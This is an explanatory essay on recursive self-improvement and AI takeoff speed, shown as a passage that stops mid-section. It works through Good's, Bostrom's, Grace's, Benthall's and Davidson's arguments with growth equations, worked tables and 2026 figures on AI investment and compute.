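# The shift of optimisation to the AI system itself, and the cascade of improvement in a fast takeoff

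## What would it mean for an AI system to improve itself?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to make a better AI system, which then helps to make an even better one. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work. AI systems now do some of it, including writing code for their successors, speeding up the programs that run on AI chips and carrying out experiments. If each improvement made further ones easier or quicker to get, there would be an improvement cascade. A strong enough cascade might take AI from roughly human level to far beyond it in a short time. Writers on the subject call this transition the takeoff, and they have argued for decades about whether it would be fast. Much of the argument depends on mundane facts about how AI research works and what resources it uses.

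### How people improve a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, at present a very large neural network that has learned from text, code and images. Improving one mostly means making the next one. A researcher has an idea, such as feeding in the training data in a different order. Someone writes the code, then trains a few small models with the change and a few without it. Most ideas fail at this stage. Some that help small models don't help large ones, so the team tests the rest at larger scale and puts whatever still works into one long training run. The team then trains the model further to follow instructions and work through problems, and tests it.

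In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) lists ways AI could take over some of this work. It could design better chips or speed up their manufacture. It could make the main training run cheaper or the resulting model more capable. It could also adjust its own weights (the numbers a network learns in training) or rewrite its harness (the surrounding software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions). None of these is instant, and for many of them one cycle of improvement takes months or years.

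*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists researchers, data and computing power as the inputs to improving an AI system. It divides computing power into training compute, which produces the final model; experiment compute, which is used for trials; and inference compute, which runs finished models, including those that work as programmers or research assistants. The division matters because an AI system that produces ideas twice as fast still has to wait for chips to test them on.

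Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 percent of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments, a category that covers all training that did not directly shape a public product. They also cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up around a third of the cost of training a model. They found no public figures for how much inference compute companies use for research, which is a significant gap because AI labour runs on inference compute.

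Much of the progress from AI research comes from algorithmic efficiency, which means using less computing power to reach a given level of capability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled between nine and ten times in seven years, or about once every nine months. Human researchers drove most of that improvement, with fast-growing staffs and supplies of chips.

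### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good, then at Oxford and the nearby Atlas Computer Laboratory, gave the classic argument for an explosive outcome in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It is very short. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
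3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and machine intelligence would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. As Ord points out, Good implies that the redesign can be repeated but never states it. Repetition alone is not enough for an explosion, and Good also assumes that a better designer finds the next improvement no harder than the last designer found the previous one.

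The pace of improvement depends on how quickly the work needed for each redesign grows. Suppose that each machine is twice as good a designer as the one before, and that the first redesign takes a year. If every redesign needs the same amount of work, the rounds take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and even an endless series of them would fit within two years. If the work doubles each time, every round takes a year. If the work triples each time, the rounds take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress keeps slowing even though each machine is cleverer than its designer. Good's argument requires the work to grow more slowly than the designers' ability, and the four steps don't show that it will.

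Cunningham and colleagues also make this objection, and add that the explosion may not happen because ideas become harder to find, or because the loop comes to depend on some input, such as chips or data, that clever design does not supply. Neither objection refutes Good, but they make the outcome he considered certain depend on quantities, which most of the serious work since has studied.

### What counts as self-improvement

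People now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. A note by two researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, sorts the definitions. All of them involve some feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Some people apply the term to any such feedback. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and still others require a process that runs without people. Two people who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

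The most modest case is a tool that helps its makers develop AI. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose and revise programs, has found algorithms that were then used in the infrastructure for AI development. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) classes such loops as weak and holds that they are arguably already at work. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) holds that such a tool makes training or inference cheaper without making the research process that produced the gain any more efficient. This distinction seems less sharp in practice, because cheaper training also makes the next team's experiments cheaper.

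A much bigger step is a system that does most of the research on its successor. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Claude's developer Anthropic, reserves the term for the extreme form, in which a system designs and develops its successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. Strictly speaking, such a system does not improve itself, because the old model stays unchanged while it builds a new one. Arguments about fast takeoff mostly concern systems that build their successors, including partial versions in which people still pick the problems.

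Self-improvement can also mean that a system edits itself, which is what the phrase suggests to most newcomers. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires that the system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised version for later work and later improvement. The harness is the easiest part to edit because it is ordinary text and code. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the terms for self-improvement were applied to everything from agents that rewrite their own code to models that reread a draft and fix a mistake, a gain that is lost when the session ends. Nearly all of the papers study bounded self-refinement, in which a system gets better against a fixed outside test and people audit the results.

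Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Self-training works in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer, and degrades where it cannot. So the ability to edit itself is of little use to a system without a reliable test for telling good edits from bad ones, and a system with such a test could just as well use it to build a successor.

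### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Faster and faster" can describe several kinds of growth. In each row below, capability starts at 1 in an arbitrary unit and reaches 2 after two years.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | no finite value |

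Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time never changes (here it is two years). In hyperbolic growth the doubling time shrinks, and the curve climbs towards a vertical line at a definite date.

Ord sets out the standard way to get all three kinds of growth from one equation, dA/dt = kA^p, where A is capability, k is a constant and p sets how strongly present capability feeds into further progress. Growth is linear when p = 0, exponential when p = 1 and hyperbolic when p is above 1. The hyperbolic row in the table uses p = 2 and k = 1/4. When p is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than any exponential, as in the redesign example where the work triples each round.

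The hyperbolic row also matches a 1985 toy model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, which Ord retells. In the model, AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and they run on those same computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. By the end of the fourth year, the calculated speed is infinite.

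Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes capability would actually become infinite. A real process would hit some limit first, but the model is still useful because it might describe much of the growth before then. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capability that goes to infinity in finite time, whereas most writers use it loosely for any very rapid rise.

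In the early columns, the hyperbola is the lowest of the three curves at year 1 and level with the other two at year 2. Rapid progress over a couple of years is therefore poor evidence about which curve AI is on. To identify a hyperbola, one would need to see doubling times keep shrinking, with some confidence that what was being measured had not changed.

### Measuring capability

There is no agreed unit for A. Ord notes that even people who think intelligence is real and important disagree about what it is. Researchers use proxies instead, two of which are very common.

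The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one number. Any single benchmark is useful only for a while, since early models score near zero on it and later ones near the maximum. Epoch therefore assumes that each model has a single level of ability and each benchmark a level of difficulty, then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. This lets it compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, provided enough models were tested on more than one. The zero point and the size of a point are conventions, so one model can be described as ten points ahead of another but not as 10 percent more capable.

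Two models with the same index may have different strengths, and so differ a good deal in how useful they are to a research team. The index does not measure anything the benchmarks leave out, which includes most of what people mean by judgement about which experiment to run. Test questions also leak into training data, which can raise a model's score without improving its ability.

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, human working time. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives AI models the same tasks. Models usually succeed at the short ones and fail at the long ones. The time horizon is the task length at which a model has a 50 percent chance of success. A four-hour horizon means about even odds on tasks of this kind that take skilled people four hours. People often misread it as meaning that the model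 works for four hours, or that it can do any job a person could do in a morning.

The tasks are self-contained and mostly scored automatically, whereas a real research project depends on half-remembered context, colleagues, and goals that shift halfway through. A 50% success rate is also too low for work that nobody will check, and horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. Once a model completes nearly every task in the collection, the tasks can no longer measure how much more it could do.

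Cunningham and colleagues use both measures as examples of common metrics and say that both have flaws. For studying a cascade, the most serious omission is that neither measures how much faster AI research goes when a model gains ten points or doubles its horizon. The economists consider this effect of capability on research the hardest link to measure.

### How fast is a fast takeoff?

The usual scale for takeoff speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom chose these ranges with people's ability to respond in mind. In a fast takeoff, people would hardly have time to notice, let alone deliberate, while a slow one would give them time to build new institutions.

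Recent writers often call a takeoff that lasts months fast, though it would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. The change is understandable because training one frontier model can take months, so a takeoff within days would require large gains from something much quicker than training a new model from scratch. But it makes forecasts harder to compare, because someone who rejects a takeoff over a weekend and someone who predicts one over a year may appear to disagree when they hold the same view.

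Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. He reasoned from the ratio of optimisation power (the effort going into improving the system) to recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it).

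## What changes when the system does more of the improving than its makers?

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote this ratio as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Bostrom weighted effort by quality, so an hour from a brilliant engineer counts for more than an hour from a poor one. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed for one further unit of improvement. If a team doubles its effort, progress goes twice as fast, unless recalcitrance also rises. If recalcitrance doubles too, the pace stays the same.

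The equation can't be wrong, because recalcitrance can always be calculated by dividing the effort that went in by the progress that came out. Bostrom called the equation merely qualitative until someone specifies how to quantify intelligence and effort. But it splits the question of takeoff speed into two that are easier to think about: how much effort will go into the system, and how hard will the system be to improve?

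### Where the effort comes from

Bostrom added up the effort from the system, the project that runs it and the rest of the world. The world's share includes only work that helps this system, such as better chips or published research that the project can use. At first the system contributes very little.

Bostrom expected the total optimisation applied to the system to grow in two phases. In the first, once the system reaches roughly human level, its promise leads the project to hire more researchers and buy more computing power, and outsiders take an interest. The rise would be especially steep if the success came as a surprise and a small project suddenly became the focus of worldwide research. His precedent for such concentration was the Manhattan Project, which brought a very large fraction of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos.

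The other phase begins at the crossover, the point after which most of the effort to improve the system, including designing its successor, comes from the system itself. From then on, each gain in capability adds a roughly proportional amount to the effort behind the next gain. If recalcitrance stays constant, capability grows exponentially. Bostrom thought the doubling time might be seconds in some scenarios where the improvements are software changes made at electronic speed. It would be longer where someone has to build chips or factories.

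He conceded in a note that there may be no clear moment of crossover. The system might overtake the outside team at one development task, then another, over a period of time.

### Recalcitrance near human level

Bostrom considered it very unsafe to make the natural assumption that going beyond human level must be harder than reaching it. If researchers lacked only one idea for human-level AI, and that idea eluded them for years, finding it might take the system from well below human level to well above it without stopping in between.

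Bostrom also imagined a system made of specialised problem-solvers and a general reasoner. While the reasoner gives worse answers than the specialists, improving it doesn't raise the system's overall performance, so the system seems very hard to improve. Once the reasoner overtakes the specialists, each further gain immediately improves the whole system's performance. People may also misjudge progress because they compare machines with themselves. Following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bostrom suggested that the gap between a dull person and a brilliant one looks huge to people but may be tiny on a scale that covers all possible minds.

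Some gains might not need better algorithms. If the first human-level program ran on a single PC, a million dollars would buy thousands of times more computing power, which could run more copies of the program or run it faster. Bostrom called such unused capacity a hardware overhang. The system might also gain from content it had not yet read. A machine that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but vastly faster than any person, could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks and then know more than anyone alive.

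Bostrom also gave reasons not to exclude a slow takeoff. The easiest improvements often come first, so later ones are harder. The first human-level system might come from a large project that already uses very expensive supercomputers and can't buy a thousand times more computing power. Chips might also have stopped getting cheaper by then. He was unsure how hard it would be to improve the software of a human-level system.

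Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, found the case for low recalcitrance weak. In *Superintelligence 6*, her 2014 post on the chapter, and the discussion under it, she asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read. A project that could gain a lot from cheap hardware would probably have bought it earlier. She also noted that using up an overhang gives only a single boost.

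Her objection has held up well, because today's language models don't fit the picture of a clever program that has read little and runs on a small computer. They learn from enormous amounts of text long before they match people at everything, and their developers already use very large computing clusters.

Grace also pointed out that the missing insight is the only one of Bostrom's reasons about algorithms that is a reason for recalcitrance to be low. The two-part system and the human-centred scale are reasons people might mistake low recalcitrance for high. That seems right, although such a mistake would still matter to anyone hoping for a warning. She thought that cases of a missing insight rarely happen on a large scale, and that one could tell the same story about any project.

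### A worked example

Putting numbers into the equation makes the role of the crossover easier to see. The numbers below are hypothetical.

dI/dt = (h + sI) / (R0 × I^p)

Here, I is the system's capability, which starts at 1, and dI/dt is its increase per year. The top line is optimisation power. People supply a fixed amount, h = 10, and the system supplies an amount proportional to its capability, with the constant of proportionality s = 1. The bottom line is recalcitrance, which starts at R0 = 10. The exponent p sets how recalcitrance changes as the system improves. Recalcitrance rises with capability when p = 1, stays constant when p = 0 and falls when p = −1.

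Total effort starts at 11 and recalcitrance at 10, so capability initially grows by 1.1 units a year whatever the value of p. Crossover, when the system supplies as much effort as the people do, comes at I = 10 in every case. The last column gives the time the second climb would take if the system contributed nothing (s = 0).

| Recalcitrance | Years from 1 to 10 (crossover) | Years from 10 to 100 | Years from 10 to 100 with outside effort alone |
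|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (p = 1) | 30 | 730 | 4,950 |
| Constant (p = 0) | 6.0 | 17 | 90 |
| Falling (p = −1) | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

Nothing abrupt happens at crossover. The system supplies 9 percent of the effort at the start, a third at I = 5, half at I = 10 and 91 percent at I = 100. At crossover the total effort is 20, only twice what people supply. The total rises by about 1 percent between I = 9.9 and I = 10.1, so an outside observer would see no break in the curve.

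Bostrom's own illustration can give a different impression. He supposed that a constant outside effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capability, as in the bottom row of the table. He added the system's own effort only from crossover onward. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within about 18 months of crossover. Leaving out the system's growing contribution before crossover makes the curve bend more sharply at that point than it would if the contribution had built up gradually.

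*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a more elaborate model to describe a related threshold, the point at which a small gain in research ability starts to grow from one development cycle to the next instead of fading. In this model, a system passes the threshold smoothly, so at first the change may be hard to tell from ordinary acceleration. Fast progress doesn't prove that a system has passed it, because money and staff can produce the same speed.

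The date of crossover is also a poor guide to the speed of progress, because more outside investment can speed up progress while delaying crossover. Suppose that recalcitrance is constant and people double their effort to 20. The system now reaches a capability of 100 after 17 years instead of 23, counting from the start. But crossover moves to I = 20 and arrives after 6.4 years instead of 6.0, because the system has more outside effort to match.

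The speed of the climb after crossover depends mostly on recalcitrance. The last two columns of the table show that the system's contribution makes the climb about four to seven times faster in every case, which supports Bostrom's claim that the feedback tends to speed up a takeoff. Yet with rising recalcitrance, that contribution cuts the climb from almost five thousand years to about seven hundred, which is still too slow to count as a fast takeoff. Even a gentler rise slows the climb considerably. With p = 0.5, the system takes about 13 years to reach crossover and another 106 to get from 10 to 100.

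If recalcitrance is constant, growth is less dramatic than the word "exponential" suggests. Capability grows by 110 percent a year at the start, 20 percent a year at crossover and 11 percent a year at I = 100. The absolute yearly gains increase, but the percentage rate falls because outside effort matters a lot to a small system and less and less as the system grows. If recalcitrance falls, the percentage rate climbs from the beginning, long before the system does most of the improving.

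Recalcitrance could be so low overall that it would hardly matter whether it rose or fell. If R0 were a thousand times smaller, every climb in the table would be a thousand times quicker, and even with rising recalcitrance the system would get from 10 to 100 in about nine months. But it would also have gone from 1 to 10 in eleven days. For the example to combine years of slow approach with a sudden climb, something has to change along the way, such as recalcitrance falling or the system's effort growing faster than its capability, perhaps because its owners start running many more copies.

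### Would growing effort bring the crossover about?

Grace's main objection concerns effort, the other half of the ratio. She rewrote Bostrom's chapter as a ten-step argument, and the step she judged most controversial was an assumption she had to supply herself. The assumption is that if the ratio of effort to recalcitrance is high before crossover, either growth is already explosive or crossover is close. She agreed that people would put more effort into a promising AI system. But effort on all sorts of projects goes up all the time, and those projects don't come to rival the rest of the world in producing what they need for their own improvement.

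She used Google to show how demanding this is. If the company made its search engine 10 percent faster, staff who spend perhaps 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches would save 0.05 percent of their time. The next improvement would then arrive 1.0005 times as fast, which is a negligible gain. If Google also drove its employees' cars, arranged their meals and organised their thoughts, and improved all these services by 10 percent at once, the staff might become nearly 10 percent more productive. In her view, Google would reach crossover only at that point.

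She also looked briefly at renewable energy, where government spending rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis. She saw surprisingly little connection between the funding and several measures of technical progress, some of which followed almost straight lines. She didn't investigate further, and one technology can't settle the matter, but the example is some evidence against the expectation that a surge of investment will bring a surge of results.

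The best reply is that a sufficiently capable AI system could do a researcher's job, whereas a faster search engine saves only a little of the researcher's day. AI systems already write code for their successors, so their output contributes directly to AI development. The system also doesn't have to match the whole economy, since Bostrom counts only the effort that goes into improving that system.

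This reply is strong if "effort" means the work of programmers and researchers. It is much weaker if effort includes the chip industry's work, as Bostrom's definition of the world's share seems to. A system that did all of a laboratory's programming might still depend on outsiders for every improvement in its hardware. In the worked example, counting ten times as much outside effort would move the crossover from a capability of 10 to 100. So people who disagree about how close the crossover is may be disagreeing about what counts as effort. Grace seems right that Bostrom's case for his conclusion was insufficient, though she did not claim that the conclusion was false.

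### The missing scale

Grace also complained that the chapter gives no quantitative sense of how much effort would grow or where the crossover lies. The lack of a scale matters because, without an agreed unit of capability, a claim that recalcitrance is rising or falling has no definite meaning. If a system gains one point a year from constant effort, its recalcitrance is constant. If someone else scores the same system by the square of those points, its score goes from 1 to 4 to 9 to 16. The yearly gains are now 3, 5 and 7, so recalcitrance appears to fall, even though only the scoring has changed.

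One remedy is to measure capability by the research effort it supplies. The worked example does this by setting s = 1, so a system with twice the capability contributes twice the effort. Whether recalcitrance rises or falls then becomes a question of fact, at least in principle. Answering it is hard because it requires working out how much human effort an AI system replaces.

Ord describes how recent growth models avoid the difficulty by tracking the efficiency of AI systems instead of their intelligence. Suppose a system can already do research as well as a person. If its developers halve the computing power it needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which doubles the supply of research labour. Everything in this calculation has a unit. Ord points out that such a model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than of intelligence. He regards it as something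 of a lower bound, because the systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

Cunningham and colleagues keep capability in their model and measure it with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They ask how much more productive AI research becomes when models gain one point on the index, which is the kind of number Grace found missing. On their rough figures, the feedback in 2026 is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. This answer may be wrong, but critics can identify which number they would change.

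### The recalcitrance of prediction

The other well-known reply to Bostrom accepts his equation but argues that recalcitrance will rise too much for an explosion. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) starts with a system whose effort grows linearly with its intelligence, as in the worked example. If recalcitrance is constant, the system's intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also grows linearly with intelligence, the two increases eventually cancel out and intelligence rises by a fixed amount each year. The top row of the table shows this case, in which the climb takes 730 years.

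Bostrom says that improvement often gets harder as the easy gains run out, so Benthall was wrong to write that Bostrom does not mention the possibility of rising recalcitrance. Bostrom argues that a fast takeoff could happen even with moderately rising recalcitrance if effort grew quickly enough. The disagreement is therefore about whether effort or recalcitrance would grow faster.

To find out, Benthall proposed looking at one particular ability instead of intelligence in general. He chose prediction, since a system that can't predict the results of a change to itself will struggle to choose good changes. He modelled it with Bayes' rule:

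P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

In this rule, H is a hypothesis and D is the data. The system starts with a prior, P(H), which is the probability it gives the hypothesis before seeing the data. It then considers how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and ends up with a revised probability, P(H|D). Benthall saw four ways for such a system to predict better:

- It could calculate more accurately, but no calculation can be better than perfect.
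- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one, because anything it learns from evidence counts as data.
- It could get better data. Here Benthall saw no upper bound and listed the recalcitrance as unknown, because collecting data depends on the world outside the system.

He concluded that a system that could change only its own algorithms would soon run out of improvements and need faster hardware and better data.

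The weak point is the word "soon". A limit slows progress only when a system gets near it, and we can't tell how far today's systems are from a perfect calculation just because one exists. The 700-fold fall in the computing power needed to match GPT-2 suggests that there was much room for improvement in 2019, but it doesn't show how much is left. Benthall's limit on speed also assumes fixed hardware, whereas a useful system would probably attract money for more chips.

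Benthall's treatment of the prior is right by definition but may mislead. A neural network's design makes some patterns easier to learn than others, much as a prior does, and researchers improve designs by trying them out. An AI system could do the same when it builds a successor. Benthall could reasonably answer that such trials are a way of collecting data, but his argument would then depend almost entirely on data, the one factor whose recalcitrance he could not estimate.

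Benthall described his case against an intelligence explosion as "not a decisive argument". One reader on the forum LessWrong therefore said the subtitle of *Don't Fear the Reaper*, which promises to refute Bostrom, was hyperbole. The reader added that Benthall's interest in regulating computing hardware and data storage suggests he knew he had not refuted Bostrom.

The argument is most useful as a reason to ask where a self-improving system would get its data. When a machine can check the answers, more computing power yields more data. But finding out whether a new training method works on a large model requires training one, and even a much cleverer system probably couldn't skip every such trial.

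## How does growing investment speed up improvement?

Testing a new training method takes chips, and chips cost money. A company with a more capable model can sell more of its services and raise more from investors. It can spend this money on chips, staff and data, which help it make a better model. This loop would work even if AI systems did no research. Where they do some of it, extra chips also let them do more.

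### The money loop in 2026

Alphabet, Google's parent company, described the loop when it reported its results in April 2026. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that strong returns on AI reinforced the company's conviction to invest, and that she expected capital spending to rise significantly again in 2027 (Fortune, 2026). Revenue at Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, had grown 63 percent in a year, and the business had a backlog of $462 billion.

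Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the world's AI hardware. They invested $496.7 billion in data centres and other fixed assets in the first nine months of 2026, up from $257.4 billion a year earlier, according to a Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the nine-month total slightly higher, at over $515 billion, and the sum of the companies' own full-year forecasts at $720–740 billion. That is far more than analysts expected in January, when they forecast almost $500 billion for the year from these four companies and Apple together (Otto, 2026, *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview*).

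Only part of this money improves AI. A chip used to answer customers' questions earns revenue but doesn't train the next model. Some of the increase also reflects higher prices. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft, Meta And Google Just Silenced AI Spending Critics*, writes that companies raised their spending plans in April partly because components, including memory chips, had become more expensive.

For the companies that build frontier models, the best figures are growth rates, which Cunningham and colleagues collected from several estimates.

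| Link in the loop | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Revenue of AI companies | about 3 times |
| Total staff of frontier laboratories, 2023–2025 | 2–3 times |
| World stock of AI computing power | about 3.3 times |
| Computing power used to train notable models, since 2010 | 4–5 times |

The revenue figure does not show the large differences between companies, and Anthropic is an outlier. Outsiders also see revenue figures only occasionally, and have hardly any figures for what laboratories spend on data.

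Most of the laboratories' funding comes from investors rather than revenue. These investors expect returns from models that don't exist yet, so the loop of investment and improvement can run faster than sales would allow. But it could slow down if they lose confidence, even while the models are still getting better.

A laboratory that gets more chips will probably use most of them to try out ideas rather than to train larger models. Besides the earlier estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research compute for experiments, Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

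It also takes time to turn money into working chips, because someone has to build the data centre, connect it to a power supply and install the hardware. Fitzgerald reports that in October Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Delays like this limit the speed of the whole loop. Suppose each trip round the loop doubles the money available for chips. Spending then doubles every year if a trip takes one year, but grows by only 41 percent a year if it takes two. Construction still takes time even if investors pay before the revenue arrives. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the one in which AI improves its own algorithms.

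### Davidson's model of rising spending and gradual automation

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, presents an early model that combines growing investment with the gradual automation of research. The model estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. Most of this period comes before what Bostrom called the takeoff.

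The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the product of three things:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. He thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. Takeoff time is this gap in compute divided by the speed at which developers cross it.

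Davidson first estimated the speed assuming no help from AI. Effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, because developers can devote a growing share of the world's AI chips to a single training run. Once that share can't rise further, growth drops to about 2.5-fold a year. On these assumptions, it takes 8 years to cross the gap. A more careful treatment of human investment, with extra bottlenecks, lengthened this to 12 years. When Davidson then assumed that AI would take over a rising share of the work in software research, chip research and the rest of the economy, the time fell to 5 years.

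In this model, human investment alone gets AI across the whole gap in 12 years, and automation cuts that to 5. When Davidson ran the model many times with different plausible assumptions, the median time was 3 years, and a tenth of the runs took less than ten months. He also guessed that going from full automation to superintelligence would take less than a year.

Those numbers depend on assumptions that look more doubtful now. The model does not represent data separately, and it leaves out the delays in developing and deploying AI systems. Davidson described his probabilities as "massively in flux". More recent models are used less to predict a date than to find the threshold at which progress would keep speeding up, and to identify the quantities someone would have to measure to tell whether AI has reached it.

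### When could the money loop accelerate by itself?

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general form of this threshold. It models a network of research sectors in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Growth slows as new ideas get harder to find, but it speeds up through two feedback loops, because the sectors help each other and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

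In symbols, the condition is:

ρ(M) > 1

M is a grid with a row and a column for each stock that builds up over time, such as algorithmic efficiency or training chips. Each entry is an elasticity, the percentage change in one stock's absolute growth when another stock is 1 percent larger. The dominant eigenvalue of M, written ρ(M), measures the combined strength of all the loops.

In a hypothetical example with two stocks, algorithms and chips, a 1 percent rise in either stock speeds up additions to that stock by 0.5 percent and additions to the other by 0.6 percent. If both stocks rise by 1 percent, additions to each speed up by 1.1 percent. Additions have then grown by more than the stocks, so the percentage growth rate rises, and ρ(M) is 1.1. If chips still help people find algorithms but better algorithms bring in no money for chips, the loop is broken, ρ(M) falls to 0.5, and the percentage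 growth rate falls.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation in which fully automated software research plus 5 percent automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning a point at which the calculated growth has no limit. Five percent is a small share, but fully automating software research is a very demanding condition. They also find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the remaining tasks quickly enough.

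Cunningham and colleagues apply the same condition to AI development and split it into three channels, whose strengths must add up to more than 1:

- More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which then help to find further efficiencies.
- More capable models bring in money for training compute and data, which produce more capable models.
- The same money buys compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, which improves the algorithms.

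Let A be algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ the rate at which it improves, C capability and Y income. T, E and K are training, experiment and inference compute, and D is data. If e(Y,C) means the percentage rise in Y when C rises by 1 percent, and likewise for the other pairs, the condition is:

e(Ȧ,C) × e(C,A) / (1 − e(Ȧ,A))

+ e(Y,C) × (e(C,T) + e(C,D))

+ e(Y,C) × e(C,A) × (e(Ȧ,E) + e(Ȧ,K)) / (1 − e(Ȧ,A))

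> 1

Each line is one channel, in the same order as the list. The term 1 − e(Ȧ,A) represents how hard it is to find further improvements. As they get harder to find, the term grows and the first and third channels weaken. If better models bring in no extra money, e(Y,C) is zero and only the first channel remains.

The second channel is spending on training compute and data. If 1 percent more of both eventually brought in more than 1 percent more money, progress could keep accelerating through this spending alone, without any research into algorithms.

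Rough figures exist only for the first channel. They imply a strength of about 0.6, which is probably too high because it relies on Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR note, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose". If 0.6 were right, the two money channels would have to supply the other 0.4. Nobody in the group has estimated those channels yet, and Cunningham and colleagues list this as future work.

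The evidence on e(Y,C) depends heavily on whose income Y is. If Y is the output of the whole economy, the effect still looks small. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. If Y is the income of one AI company, the effect is large, since revenue has been tripling every year.

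The money loop is much stronger for an AI company than for the world because the company can grow by attracting money from elsewhere. This works well as long as AI is a small part of the economy. The condition also assumes that 1 percent more income buys 1 percent more new compute, which becomes less realistic when rising demand for the same chips pushes up their prices.

### Growing investment and the crossover

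In the earlier worked example for Bostrom's equation, a single increase in outside effort sped up progress but delayed the crossover. If outside effort keeps growing, the crossover may never happen.

The table below uses the version with constant recalcitrance and the same starting values, but outside effort now grows by a fixed percentage each year.

| Yearly growth in outside effort | Years until capability reaches 100 | Years until crossover |
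|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 6 |
| 10 percent | 17 | 9 |
| 20 percent | 14 | 20 |
| 100 percent | 6 | never |

Progress is fastest in the bottom row, where the system's share of the effort levels off at about 14 percent and the crossover never happens. With these numbers, any growth in outside effort above roughly 22 percent a year prevents a crossover. Someone relying on the crossover to warn of rapid progress would therefore miss it.

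Frontier laboratories have been growing far faster than that, with their staff doubling or tripling each year, but they may still reach a crossover. In the example, the system's contribution grows only with its capability, whereas a real company can also pay to run more copies. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Such investment increases the work the system does and may bring the crossover closer.

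Outside effort also can't keep doubling forever. When its growth slows, the system's contribution to its own improvement can catch up, even though progress is then slower than it would have been with more money.

### Does early spending help or hinder a later cascade?

A company that already owns many chips has an advantage once AI systems become good researchers. With ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many AI researchers and give them ten times the compute for experiments.

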